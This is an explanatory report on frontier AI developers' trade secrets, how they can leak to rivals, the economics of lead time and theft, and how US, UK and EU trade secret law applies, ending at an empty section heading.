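# Rivalry between frontier AI developers and the risk to their confidential information

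## What do frontier AI developers keep secret, and who could use it?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them. As of late 2026, the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of his rocket firm SpaceX. China also has several, including DeepSeek. These companies sell similar products to many of the same customers, and each holds information that would save the others time or money. This includes technical information, such as the finished model or the method for making it, and ordinary business information, such as prices, launch dates and the terms of a chip contract.

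Outsiders can list only some of what frontier AI developers keep secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped write, found that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies build, safeguard and test most advanced models. It also acknowledges that companies sometimes have to withhold details to protect trade secrets. Most existing lists come from lawyers and security researchers.

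### From raw data to finished product

A frontier model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple, connected computing units. Every connection has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts those weights when the model gets something wrong. Anyone who copies the full set of weights can run the model.

Developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and decide how much of each kind to use. A rival would want to know what the final mix contained, how the developer filtered it and which suppliers sold or labelled the data. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The secrets at this stage are the layout of the network, the training algorithm and its settings, and the developer's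 rules of thumb for how performance grows with size. They also include data-centre design, because running that many chips at once takes specialised skill. Anthropic uses four families of chips, and Mint's *Anthropic diversifies AI chips, OpenAI turns to Google* quotes the company's statement to investors that this flexibility "took years and significant investment to build".

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but little polish. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They keep the reward design secret: which tasks the model practises on, what counts as success, and who or what does the scoring. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists "training and reinforcement datasets and protocols" among AI companies' most valuable assets, along with the weights.

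Developers alternate this training with tests until the model does what they intended. The results show where the model is strong and where it fails. Even the fact that a company is pursuing or has reached a certain capability can be a trade secret, according to Hattingh (2025) in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*. At deployment, the developer builds the model into a product with a chat window, filters and web access, and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions for how the model deals with users. Product plans and pricing also belong to this stage.

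Hattingh adds research ideas, business strategy and "knowledge of what does not work". A finished model doesn't reveal which training runs failed, so a rival who wants to avoid the same failures has to learn about them from inside the company that trained it.

All these lists probably include too much. Companies have an incentive, as Hattingh points out, to treat anything arguable as a trade secret until somebody challenges them, and often nobody does. Developers also differ in what they keep secret. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the law blog Written Description, notes that OpenAI and Meta have both published the weights of some models while keeping others closed.

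### How a secret gets out

The secrets differ greatly in how someone could take them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, gives the fullest account for techniques and know-how, and uses the term "algorithmic insights" for them. It covers how large and complex an insight is, how many people need it for their work, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can detect it from how the product behaves.

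An idea can leak through conversation. The RAND study gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most current models. It is among the most important inventions in the field, but it is so compact that experts at the study's workshop thought something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a security team can't simply put its effort into the few most valuable assets.

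The code for a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, too many to memorize, but it fits on a laptop. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that one of its engineers had uploaded xAI's source code to a personal cloud account and then copied it to his own computer. OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) recounts the allegation and denies that OpenAI ever acquired the code.

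Model weights are easier to defend because the files are very large. A company can keep them on a few guarded servers and ban copies on laptops, which removes many of the ways to steal them. They are still an obvious target because, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts it, they are the end product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and engineers. It is less clear how much they reveal about how the model was made. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a thief would learn little beyond the model's architecture. If the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, however, the thief could also get secrets by questioning the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The two positions are compatible, and both imply that a company could have its weights stolen and still keep most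 of its methods secret.

Any customer can study a model's behaviour without stealing anything, because the developer sells access to it. Customers can time the model's answers to infer something about its design, or collect the answers and train another model on them, a practice known as distillation. Once one company had released a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, every competitor could see that the approach worked, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the outputs.

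Most secrets also exist in several forms. A training recipe is recorded in code and internal documents, and the people who wrote it know it too. Even if a developer locks down the code repository, the recipe can still leak through the documents or the people.

### Confidentiality agreements, and secrecy against patents

The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement, also known as a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract in which someone who will see private information promises not to pass it on. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, recommends in *Trade Secrets* that both employees and business partners sign one. Someone who might pay for a secret has to see it to judge what it is worth, so the two sides should sign an agreement first, as WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

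Confidentiality duties depend on the contract's terms. In October 2025, according to Written Description, OpenAI's terms for business customers bound both sides to confidentiality, while its terms for ordinary ChatGPT users included no confidentiality promise. A signed agreement lets the owner sue someone who breaks it, but nobody can inspect what a departing engineer remembers.

Trade secret law supplements the contracts. A trade secret is information that is worth money because competitors lack it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep from them. The owner registers nothing and pays no fee. Protection has no fixed end, but it covers only unauthorised disclosure and use, and it ends once the information becomes generally known or someone else discovers it independently, according to *Trade Secret Policy*, an archived page of the US patent office.

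Unlike a trade secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish a description of the invention detailed enough for others to follow. In return, the inventor can stop others from using the invention, generally for 20 years. A patent also protects against reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, while trade secret law does not.

Developers still do better to keep most AI methods secret than to patent them. Patent offices and courts may regard an algorithm as an abstract idea, which nobody can patent. According to Wright, in a student post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, patent law doesn't cover much of what gives an AI company its edge, including training data, tuning methods and knowledge of failed approaches. US patent law also requires a human inventor and secrecy does not, which matters for anything an AI system came up with by itself.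 Copyright is not a safe substitute either. The law firm Jones Day warns buyers of AI companies in *Buying The Black Box* (2026) that the legal treatment of trained weights remains unsettled.

The most persuasive argument against patenting a training method is that infringement would be hard to detect. A rival that copied the method would use it inside its own data centre, where the patent holder could not see it. Written Description credits the lawyer Ken Corsello with the general argument that if a method is hard enough to discover that it qualifies as a trade secret, infringement of a patent on it would also be very hard to detect. The developer would have to publish its method to get a patent it could seldom enforce.

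The pace of progress also makes patents less useful to developers. A patent application can become public after as little as 18 months. According to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls to a quarter in 16 months. A technique may therefore be obsolete before a patent on it is any use, and a developer would be reluctant to publish one that stays valuable for longer.

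Steptoe argues that competitors are getting better at reverse-engineering closed systems, and that the documentation duties in the European Union's AI Act can also undermine secrecy. OpenAI holds some patents. *OpenAI's Shift from Trade Secrets to Patent Protection*, a note from an intellectual-property firm, treats the company's recent US filings as a change of strategy, though the firm has an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion. A company can patent one invention and keep another secret, and patents probably make the most sense for features that a competitor would have to use visibly.

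### Rivals that are also partners

Frontier AI developers have to work with other companies, mainly because training and running models takes more chips, data centres and money than most of them have. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it filed in October 2026 to sell shares on the stock market. In that filing it described Google, Amazon and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

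Sales of Claude through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic. Ta Nea's *Μπαράζ αλληλοεπενδύσεων στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη δημιουργεί ανησυχίες για μετάδοση προβλημάτων* (2026), a Greek newspaper report, cites New York Times figures showing that Google has invested $33 billion since 2023. Google plans to buy another $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's stock-market listing. Nvidia, which supplies chips to much of the industry, has signalled interest in buying the same amount.

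Other competitors are linked too. Mint reports, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI intends to buy AI chips from Google, though the two companies have not settled terms. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter that compared company filings, lists SpaceX, the parent of xAI, among Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts. It counted 18 such ties and found only four that both Anthropic and the other company had named in their filings, so public information about these ties is incomplete.

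A business tie between competitors means that one company's staff handle some of the other's information as part of their normal work, though it isn't evidence that a secret has passed between them. Anthropic, for example, warns investors that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms".

### The ways in

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue 44 ways to obtain a developer's insights without permission. The experts they consulted worried most about employees who let something slip in conversation or at a conference, staff who take bribes, and former employees. They judged several methods, including obtaining insights from former employees, feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000. These are the opinions of some 20 specialists, not a count of incidents. The catalogue also includes armed break-ins and military takeover, which seem remote from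 ordinary business rivalry. It covers only unauthorised access, so it is little help with lawsuits and deal talks, where the owner hands over the files itself. The table gives the routes that matter most between competitors.

| Route | How a rival gains access | What it is most likely to yield |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | A researcher changes employer and brings along memories, or copied files | Ideas, lessons from failed runs, sometimes code |
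| Deal talks | A possible buyer or investor inspects the company before committing money | Plans, finances, contracts, technical summaries |
| Shared business partners | A cloud host, chip maker, data supplier or customer works with both companies | Prices, computing capacity, data orders |
| Model outputs | A customer questions the product at length and studies the answers or trains on them | Behaviour, sometimes the system prompt |
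| Lawsuits | Each side must give the other relevant documents and testimony | Internal messages and records, within limits the court sets |
| Intrusion | Someone breaks into networks, accounts or buildings | Code, documents, model weights |

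## What does a developer gain from a rival's secrets?

A stolen secret saves time. The developer that has it can skip some of the searching its competitor did and reach the same capability sooner than it would have alone. In exchange it risks a lawsuit, with damages to pay and perhaps a court order that delays a product, and it risks the trust of customers, partners and staff. As a calculation:

net gain = (months saved × value of a month) − (chance of detection × cost of detection)

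*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer of this size gains a tenth of a month's revenue, roughly $500 million, for each month earlier it releases a new model. Suppose also that the owner of the stolen secrets has a one-in-four chance of detecting the theft, and that detection would cost the thief $4 billion. The expected cost is then $1 billion, so the theft breaks even if it saves two months.

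| Months saved | Gain | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| 1 | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 2 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| 3 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 6 | $3 billion | $1 billion | +$2 billion |

The chance of detection matters about as much. If it drops from 25% to 5%, the expected cost falls to $200 million and the theft pays for itself after 12 days. An idea shared in conversation is much closer to the 5% case than a copied code repository is.

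Stealing a method saves a developer the time it would still have needed to find the method itself. If it was six weeks away, the theft saves at most six weeks. The developer still has to train a model, which takes just as long with a stolen method. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, assumes that a new training run takes about three months. A developer can skip that run only if it steals the finished weights.

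### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. None of the 17 models that led after GPT-4, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, stayed on top for 100 days, and the median time on top was about seven weeks.

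The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates the turnover between companies because it includes cases such as OpenAI's o1 replacing its own o1-mini. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another up to November 2026, or about one every three months since GPT-4 lost first place. Epoch also counts a model as the new leader however small its increase in score, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

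The lead last changed on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. It scored 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A few weeks earlier, Astra and another Anthropic model had shared first place, and Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) put Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 also took first place on a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, but the model it overtook there was Google's. The margins are so thin that which developer ranks second depends on the test.

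Another measure of how long an advantage lasts is the lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. That estimate treats an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that one Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, matched a level that OpenAI had reached 3.4 months earlier.

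The true lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may tune their models harder for the public tests, and notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. Newer figures on narrower skills also suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and about seven months on a furniture assembly test in September.

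The lag of four to seven months shows roughly how long a lead lasts with all the existing leaks included. Some followers may have trained on answers from the leaders' models, as Anthropic alleges of three Chinese companies, and ideas also spread through people and papers, so the followers didn't necessarily work everything out for themselves.

### Two readings of a short lead

If companies swap first place every few months, a few weeks can decide who leads, so each week is worth more. Leading can also help a developer stay ahead, because it can use the best model to speed up its own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI described this effect as maybe noticeable but not game-changing, and expected to grow. On this reading, a developer has much to gain from theft, and one that fears falling behind for good would gain even more. A developer that loses its lead may also have less time for safety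 work.

The same record also suggests that secrets lose their value quickly. A developer that would match a rival's capability in two or three months anyway gains very little by stealing the secrets behind it, and takes a large legal risk.

Both readings can be true, because the first is about the value of each month saved and the second is about the number of months saved. In the example above, saving one month at $1 billion gives the same gain as saving two months at $500 million each. Whether closer competition makes theft more tempting therefore depends on how soon the rival would have found the particular secret itself.

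### How quickly rivals find the same idea

The best-documented case is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. When it appeared, only its general design was known. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a system that came fairly close, scoring about 80% where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, according to figures Epoch read off a chart. The team did not have the exact architecture or the training innovations, which became public only on the day the team published its own system.

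Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, spread faster. OpenAI's o1 was the first, and several companies followed within months. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after the preview of o1, although it did not fully catch up.

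Epoch calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once one runner had broken it. A secret therefore loses much of its value on the day the product launches, when competitors start putting people and chips to work on the same idea.

A developer's method is worth more to a rival before launch. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. A company in DeepSeek's position could have gained up to 14 months by learning the method at the start of that period, but four at most by learning it on the day of the preview. With the round numbers used earlier, the net gains would be $6 billion and $1 billion. This comparison is close to an upper limit because it assumes that the company could have used the method straight away, and because o1 was an unusually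 large step. Redwood also thinks that insiders' head start has shrunk, because developers now release models soon after they finish them. But it was writing about what models can do, and a release doesn't necessarily explain how a developer built the model.

Views differ on how much a method is worth compared with computing power. Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs*, an essay that urges developers to tighten security, predicted that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that computing power drives most progress at the frontier. Over the period it studied, the computing power behind frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field made training 7.5 times more efficient.

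Yet it also found that developers differed by up to 61 times in the computing power they needed to reach the same capability. A competitor's methods could be worth as much to the least efficient developer as a cluster dozens of times larger, while the most efficient has little to gain from anybody. The 61-fold gap is an extreme and doesn't show the typical difference, but it suggests that the temptation is greatest for a company that has plenty of chips and uses them badly.

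A developer with too few chips gains less from a rival's secrets. Epoch looked at developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power and doubted that copied ideas could close the gap. Two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that knowledge leaking from the leading companies hasn't removed the need to experiment. The argument is weaker for secrets passing between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have enough computing power to test a new method at full scale.

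Most of these cases concern a single idea, but a rival with a long-term informant inside the company would see each improvement as it was made. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models innovation races of this kind. In its model, participants who can see the current best solution set new records at a rate on the order of 1/ln n, where n grows as attempts accumulate. For everyone else, the rate is on the order of 1/n. As n goes from 100 to 10,000, the first rate halves and the second falls to a hundredth of what it was. If real races behave at all like this, an informant with continuing access is worth far more than a single stolen file.

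### What a failed experiment is worth

Most of the computing power that AI companies pay for goes into experiments, and many experiments fail. A competitor that knows which ones failed can skip them. Suppose a team has ten plausible ways to fix a problem, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Trying them in random order takes five and a half months on average. If the team has a list of eight that failed elsewhere, it needs only a month and a half on average. The list saves four months even though it doesn't include the fix that works.

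Knowledge of a rival's failures probably also keeps its value longer after a launch than knowledge of its successes, because the product doesn't reveal what failed. Its use is also harder to trace, since copying a method may leave evidence in a company's code, but skipping an experiment does not. In the calculation, that means more months saved and a lower chance of detection.

Negative results may not transfer from one developer to another. A method can fail because the model was too small, the data were poor, or somebody made an error, so a competitor that trusts a list of failed methods could drop an idea that would have worked for it. The list also goes out of date as models change.

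### How developers guard their lead, and what it costs them

Developers have responded most visibly by publishing less. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) reported that leading companies were already releasing fewer papers about their improvements, and predicted that they would hold back more if new ideas became more important to progress. Meta also withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued publicly for open models in 2024. Commercial reasons may explain that decision just as well as fear of competitors does.

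A company's main internal defence is to divide up its information so that fewer people know a complete method and fewer machines hold it, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization. Their study sets out five levels of protection, each meant for a stronger attacker than the last. The first two are ordinary good practice, such as giving people only the information they need for their work. The third adds formal classification of documents, separate network zones and a programme to spot staff who may be leaking. This level is probably the most relevant to business rivalry, because it offers real protection against insiders and a normal company can still operate under it. The top two, meant for capable states, involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel and remote work.

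Outsiders can't easily tell how far any particular developer has gone in implementing these measures. The study says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level ones.

Departing staff take what they know with them, even when a developer compartmentalizes its information. A long notice period, with researchers paid but kept away from current work, gives their knowledge time to become outdated. Three months would be longer than the seven-week median lag at the top of Epoch's index, but shorter than the full lag of open-weight models. However, the employer pays a salary for no work, and the researcher falls behind in a fast-moving field.

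Retention pay is meant to stop people leaving. In the example above, a researcher who could save a rival three months is worth $1.5 billion to it before accounting for legal risk, so even a huge bonus would be cheap by comparison. Epoch estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But scarce talent would keep pay high anyway, so these figures don't show how much of it is for retention. Leading companies also spend heavily to poach each other's researchers, which makes retention harder.

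The drawback of strict protection that developers should worry about most is slower research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that strictly protecting methods restricts daily work more than protecting weights does, because methods are much more scattered. A team that can't see its neighbours' failed runs may repeat them. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* gives some idea of the possible scale. Participants set about 2.3 times as many new records in phases when they could see the best solution so far as in phases when they couldn't. Teams in one company share managers and goals, so the loss from restricting what they can see of each other's work is probably smaller. But even a delay of a few weeks per model would be about as long as a typical model spends in first place.

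## What does trade secret law protect, and what can a court order?

A developer whose secrets have reached a competitor can sue. In the United States, it usually sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 federal law, and often under state trade secret law too, because the federal act leaves state law in place. It has to prove that it owned a trade secret and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Under the DTSA, it must sue within three years of discovering the misappropriation, or of when it should have discovered it with reasonable care.

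Courts have decided few trade secret cases about AI models, so anyone asking how the act applies to weights, training methods and system prompts has to infer much of the answer from its wording.

### What counts as a secret

The definition of a trade secret in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* covers almost any business, scientific or technical information in any form. Even a training recipe that exists only in an engineer's head can qualify. Most disputes are therefore about the other requirements. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, the information must have economic value because it is secret, and competitors must not be able to find it out readily.

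Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. A developer that keeps its weights on a few guarded servers and limits who can reach them should easily meet the standard. A training method is harder to protect, because many employees need parts of it for their work and some of them talk to friends at other companies. Dividing up information inside the company slows research, but it gives the developer evidence that it took reasonable measures. System prompts are the weakest case, because the developer has to give the prompt to a model that any customer can question. The developer can train the model not to reveal the prompt and can ban extraction in its terms of use, but a defendant would argue that a text is poorly guarded if millions of people can try to extract it from a chatbot.

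Economic value is easy to show for model weights and most working methods. A system prompt is worth less because a competent rival can write its own.

The information must also be unknown to the people who could profit from it. The criminal statute that Congress extended in 2016 originally referred to information unknown to "the public", but Congress replaced those words with "another person who can obtain economic value" from it. So a technique that researchers at all the leading AI companies know is probably not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

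Finally, such a person must not be able to readily ascertain the information, which roughly means finding it by lawful means without much difficulty or expense. Nobody can read a model's weights from its answers, so weights pass this test unless the developer has published them. The date matters a lot for a training method, because the information must have been secret when the defendant took it. A developer has a stronger case if a rival took its method months before launch than after the product had revealed the general idea. The academic team that imitated AlphaFold 2 needed seven months, which suggests that a method can stay hard to find even when everyone can see the result. A prompt that users can extract with a few clever questions may fail the test.

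### Lawful and unlawful ways to get it

Under the DTSA, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break one. A person who acquires a secret is liable if they know, or have reason to know, that someone obtained it by such means. The owner doesn't have to show that anyone used it.

Disclosing or using a secret without consent is also misappropriation if the person knew or should have known that it came from somebody who stole it or owed the owner confidentiality. A company can therefore be liable even if it never asked anyone to steal. If a new employee hands over a rival's training code and the company builds on it, it can't avoid liability by ignoring where the code came from. Someone who receives a secret by accident, for example in a misdirected email, can also become liable by using it after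 learning that it is a trade secret.

The act expressly allows independent discovery and reverse engineering. Two developers who separately find the same training method and keep it secret can each own it as a trade secret. AI companies often arrive at similar ideas within months of each other, so independent discovery is probably the defence they will use most. Dated experiment logs would be the best evidence for it. Reverse engineering includes studying how a rival's product behaves, but lawyers dispute whether collecting a model's answers on a large scale, against its terms of use, is a lawful way to do this.

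Case law has long let employees take the ordinary knowledge of their trade to a new job. An engineer who has learned to recognise an unstable training run may use that ability anywhere, but not the exact settings of the last employer's unreleased model. Much of what makes a senior researcher valuable falls between these two examples. A researcher may sense, for instance, that an approach isn't worth trying because it failed at the last company. One could reasonably argue that this knowledge is the former employer's trade secret or that it is part of the researcher's general experience.

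### A $40 million verdict that didn't last

In February 2018, three senior engineers left Comet, which makes radio-frequency power components for chip-making machines, to work for its competitor XP Power. They took thousands of confidential files and delivered complete designs for XP's new products in nine days, according to *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. While still at Comet, one of them had offered XP's headhunter a "crew" and a "turnkey" design. The headhunter recorded the call and sent it to XP's chief executive.

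Comet sued and alleged that XP had taken 20 trade secrets, which it cut to five for the trial.

| Information | Finding | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Generator control, measurement and software | Secret, and XP misappropriated it | $5 million |
| Next-generation matching network | Secret, and XP misappropriated it | $15 million |
| Matching network already on the market | Secret, and XP misappropriated it | None awarded separately |
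| Another matching network | Secret, but XP did not misappropriate it | None |
| Manufacturing, sales and pricing | The judge ruled for XP | None |

The jury also found that XP had acted wilfully and maliciously, and added $20 million in punitive damages. The judge then permanently banned XP from using the three misappropriated secrets and awarded Comet more than $17 million in attorney fees.

In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the damages, the ban and the fees because of an error in one jury instruction. Comet had sued under both federal and California law. California law requires the defendant to prove that the information was readily ascertainable, while the DTSA requires the owner to prove that it was not. Comet dropped its California claims during the trial to keep the case simple, and XP immediately asked the judge to correct the instruction. The judge refused, so the jury decided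 a purely federal case under an instruction that wrongly placed the burden of proof on XP. *Not So Readily Ascertainable* (Fenton, 2026) treats the decision as a warning that dropping a claim can have hidden consequences.

Comet argued that its evidence was so strong that the error made no difference. One of the three judges agreed, but the majority did not, because XP's expert had testified that anyone skilled in the field could have learned much of the information from competitors' patents and from opening up products. Comet had replied mainly that XP used the stolen files, which did not address the question of what an outsider could have found lawfully.

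The three misappropriation claims must be retried unless the Supreme Court intervenes. In September, Comet asked for until 2 November 2026 to petition the Court, according to the Supreme Court docket in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026).

An AI developer could lose in the same way. Researchers publish so many papers that a defendant's expert could probably piece together a good part of any training method from public sources, and the defendant need not have read any of them. The owner would have to separate the secret parts from the public parts and value the secret parts. Comet's damages expert instead added up the development costs of whole projects, so the judges could not tell how much to reduce the award if some of the information was available elsewhere. AI developers would find the separation even harder because many of their experiments serve several methods at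 once.

### Bans on using a secret

The U.S. Code lets a court issue an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation. An injunction is an order that forbids or requires an action. The order against XP required it to quarantine the stolen information and let outsiders audit its compliance.

A DTSA injunction can't prevent a person from taking a job. A court may attach conditions to the job, such as keeping an engineer off a particular project, but only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation beyond what the person knows.

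In exceptional cases, where a ban would be unfair, the court can let the defendant keep using the secret in return for a reasonable royalty. This could matter for AI because deleting a stolen document does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. To undo that effect, a court might have to order the defendant to withdraw the model or retrain it without the document. If thousands of businesses depended on the model by then, a judge might well prefer a royalty.

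### How much a thief can owe

The owner can recover its actual loss, such as lost profits. It can also recover the defendant's unjust enrichment, meaning any gain from the secret that isn't already counted in that loss. If neither measure works well, the court can set a reasonable royalty, roughly what the defendant would have paid for permission.

Lost profits are difficult to prove between AI developers, because customers may leave over price, speed, a better chat window or a rival's legitimate research. Comet had a similar problem, because XP had not yet released any product based on the stolen designs. It therefore asked for the research and development costs that XP had avoided. An AI company would probably claim the cost of the experiments its rival skipped. However, the law on avoided costs is not settled. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), another federal appeals court struck down a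 large award of this kind.

XP also argued that Comet could not have both damages and a permanent ban, because the ban wiped out any head start. Judge Hamilton, who wrote the majority opinion in *Comet*, rejected this argument in a separate opinion. In his view, a company that could pay damages and then carry on would in effect buy a licence to use what it stole. That seems right, since the damages cover development costs already saved and the ban covers future use. But no other judge joined him on this point, so his view doesn't bind the new trial.

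If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add exemplary damages, also called punitive damages, of up to twice the compensation. The jury in *Comet* awarded $20 million in compensation, so it could have added up to $40 million in exemplary damages. It added $20 million.

These limits make damages a weak deterrent for the largest developers. Suppose a rival's secrets save a company $100 million in experiments. With the maximum exemplary damages, it would owe $300 million plus fees, which is less than the $500 million that a month's lead was worth in the earlier example. That example also assumed detection would cost the thief $4 billion. Damages alone could reach that figure only if the compensation came to at least $1.33 billion. An injunction that takes a leading model off the market could easily cost more than any of these awards, so a large developer probably has more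 reason to fear an injunction than damages.

Each side normally pays its own lawyers. The court can make the loser pay the winner's legal fees if the theft was wilful and malicious, or if the owner brought the claim in bad faith. The bad-faith rule gives some protection against a developer that sues mainly to scare its staff out of leaving or to tie up a competitor.

### Seizure without notice

In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order federal officers to seize property before its holder knows about the case. The trade secret's owner has to show, among other things, that the holder has the secret, would ignore or evade an ordinary order, and would hide or destroy the material if warned. The owner must also not have publicised the request.

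The owner must deposit security in case the seizure proves wrongful and can't take part in the search. The court takes custody of the material, keeps it offline unless both sides agree otherwise, and must hold a hearing within seven days unless the parties accept another date. Anyone harmed by a wrongful or excessive seizure can sue the owner.

The procedure suits a case where an engineer is about to leave the country with a drive full of source code, but is much less suited to a rival's data centre. The order must be as narrow as possible and should avoid interrupting the accused company's legitimate business where it can.

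### Changing jobs in California, Britain and the European Union

California law voids non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to work for a competitor after they leave. There are narrow exceptions, such as for the sale of a business. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

Some other American states let an employer argue "inevitable disclosure", meaning that a former employee's new job is so similar that they could not do it without using the old employer's secrets. California courts reject this argument. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, traces the rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which the court reasoned that inevitable disclosure would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. She also cites *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) for the rule that merely possessing a secret is not misappropriation. The owner has to show that the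 defendant itself acquired, disclosed or used the secret. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI because it failed to show this, but allowed xAI to file a new one.

An employer can't get around California's policy by suing under the DTSA, which bars injunctions that conflict with state laws protecting people's freedom to work. A developer in California can offer a departing researcher money to stay idle for three months, but it can hardly force the researcher to accept.

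Under California's rule, the owner often has to wait until something has gone wrong. A company may be almost certain that a former researcher will draw on its unreleased work and still be unable to stop the researcher from joining a competitor. The argument for the rule is that the alternative punishes people for what they know. A specialist in training frontier models has only a handful of possible employers, nearly all of them competitors, so a strict rule could shut an honest researcher out of the profession.

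Employers in the United Kingdom have more control over departing employees. A contract can require an employee to spend several months of paid notice away from work, known as garden leave. Courts can enforce this, as well as non-compete clauses that go no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, can therefore delay a researcher's move to a competitor in ways that a company in San Francisco cannot.

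The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 resembles the DTSA in its main definitions. It protects information that is secret, commercially valuable and reasonably guarded, allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, and leaves employees free to use skills they acquired honestly. It leaves non-compete clauses to national law, and several countries, including Germany, enforce them if the employer pays the employee for the restriction. Its damages are meant to match the owner's actual loss, so it doesn't provide for American-style punitive awards.

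The directive also lets courts act against goods that benefit significantly from a misappropriated secret, for example by banning or recalling them. It isn't clear whether this covers an AI model trained with a stolen method, because a model available only over the internet may not count as goods.

### When theft becomes a crime

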